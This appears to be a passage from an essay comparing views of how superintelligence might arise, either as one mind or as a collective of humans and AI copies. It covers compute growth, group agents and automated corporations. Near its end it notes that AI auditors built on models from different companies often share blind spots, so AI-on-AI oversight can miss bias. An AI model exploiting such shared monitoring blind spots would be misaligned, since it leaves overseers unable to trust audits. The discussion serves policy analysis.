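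Their own standard is a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to 2010 because experts who could use anything they invented might first build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer, and then nothing could ever count as more intelligent than people. The argument from the network's lead rules out anything more intelligent in the same way, by counting each new machine on the human side of the comparison.

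The number of machines matters too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, it would be possible to run about ten billion copies of an AI for every copy that runs today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. A network of eight billion people and trillions of AI agents might remain more capable than the agents alone, but perhaps only slightly, and the agents would be doing nearly all the work.

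The last step of the argument fails even if the network keeps a large lead. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody, gives seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that humans and machines together will always be larger than machines alone. That is true, but a crane is still larger than its operator. Similarly, a network that includes a machine can be more intelligent than the machine while the machine is more intelligent than any person, or than all people together without it.

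Two other jokes in the parody apply to remarks by Evans and colleagues, who write that intelligence has many dimensions and that it is unclear what "human scale" means when human intelligence is already collective. Size has many dimensions too, since one thing can be taller than another but lighter. This makes close cases hard to compare, but a large crane is taller, heavier and wider than a person. The parody also observes that people can join together to become larger. A crowd may well outweigh a crane, but this only means the comparison must specify a person or a crowd.

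The parody doesn't affect Heylighen's argument about sealed systems, because a crane stays the same size when locked in a shed, whereas a mind without any input might lose some of its abilities. The parody also can't show that a machine will overtake the network, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

### A city or a single mind

Evans and colleagues call the forecast of a standalone superintelligence "almost certainly wrong", though they don't claim that one is impossible. As their main evidence, they describe earlier leaps in intelligence as the appearance of new social units rather than improvements to individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. They expect AI to continue this sequence, with intelligence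 growing like a city.

The pattern may not carry over to machines. Humans had little choice but to expand socially, because nobody could enlarge a brain, copy its memories or connect it directly to another. Genewein and colleagues list these abilities among the advantages of digital systems, which can also run faster and move to better hardware. A species with all these abilities might have developed differently. AI developers have made a great deal of progress by building larger models, though they have also gained from having many copies work together.

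Genewein and colleagues treat collectives as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger models with more data and computing power, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that improves AI. They expect progress on all four at once and think an advance on one could speed up the others. For example, a group of agents might design a training method that makes an individual model more capable, or a group might improve because its members did.

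In the collective route, many human-level agents could form what philosophers call a group agent, with beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. The report's example is a fully automated corporation, which someone could design or which could develop out of a market where agents buy and sell services. Its members could also be copies of a single agent, which would communicate much faster than people. An AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management, and the limit Bar-Yam derives for a human at the top of a hierarchy would be much higher. Genewein and colleagues say it is still an open question how much near-identical models gain from working together, beyond what they achieve by working in parallel.

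Part of the disagreement is about words. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that tackles a hard problem by copying itself, giving each copy a subtask and combining the results, and they count this as a society. Genewein and colleagues would allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies, and they set their standard for superintelligence high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives. Both could be describing the same system, but they could still disagree about whether people would be essential to it and whether its members would differ enough to correct each other.

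That second question matters for policy. Evans and colleagues warn that expecting one giant mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. They recommend building institutions for AI agents in which roles matter more than who fills them, as with judge and jury in a court. In one of their examples, a labour department's AI checks a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. This could work well if the two systems have different aims and make different mistakes. But in experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, agents built on models from different companies often missed the same things. If the department's AI overlooks the same bias as the company's AI, the audit won't find it, however many agents take part.
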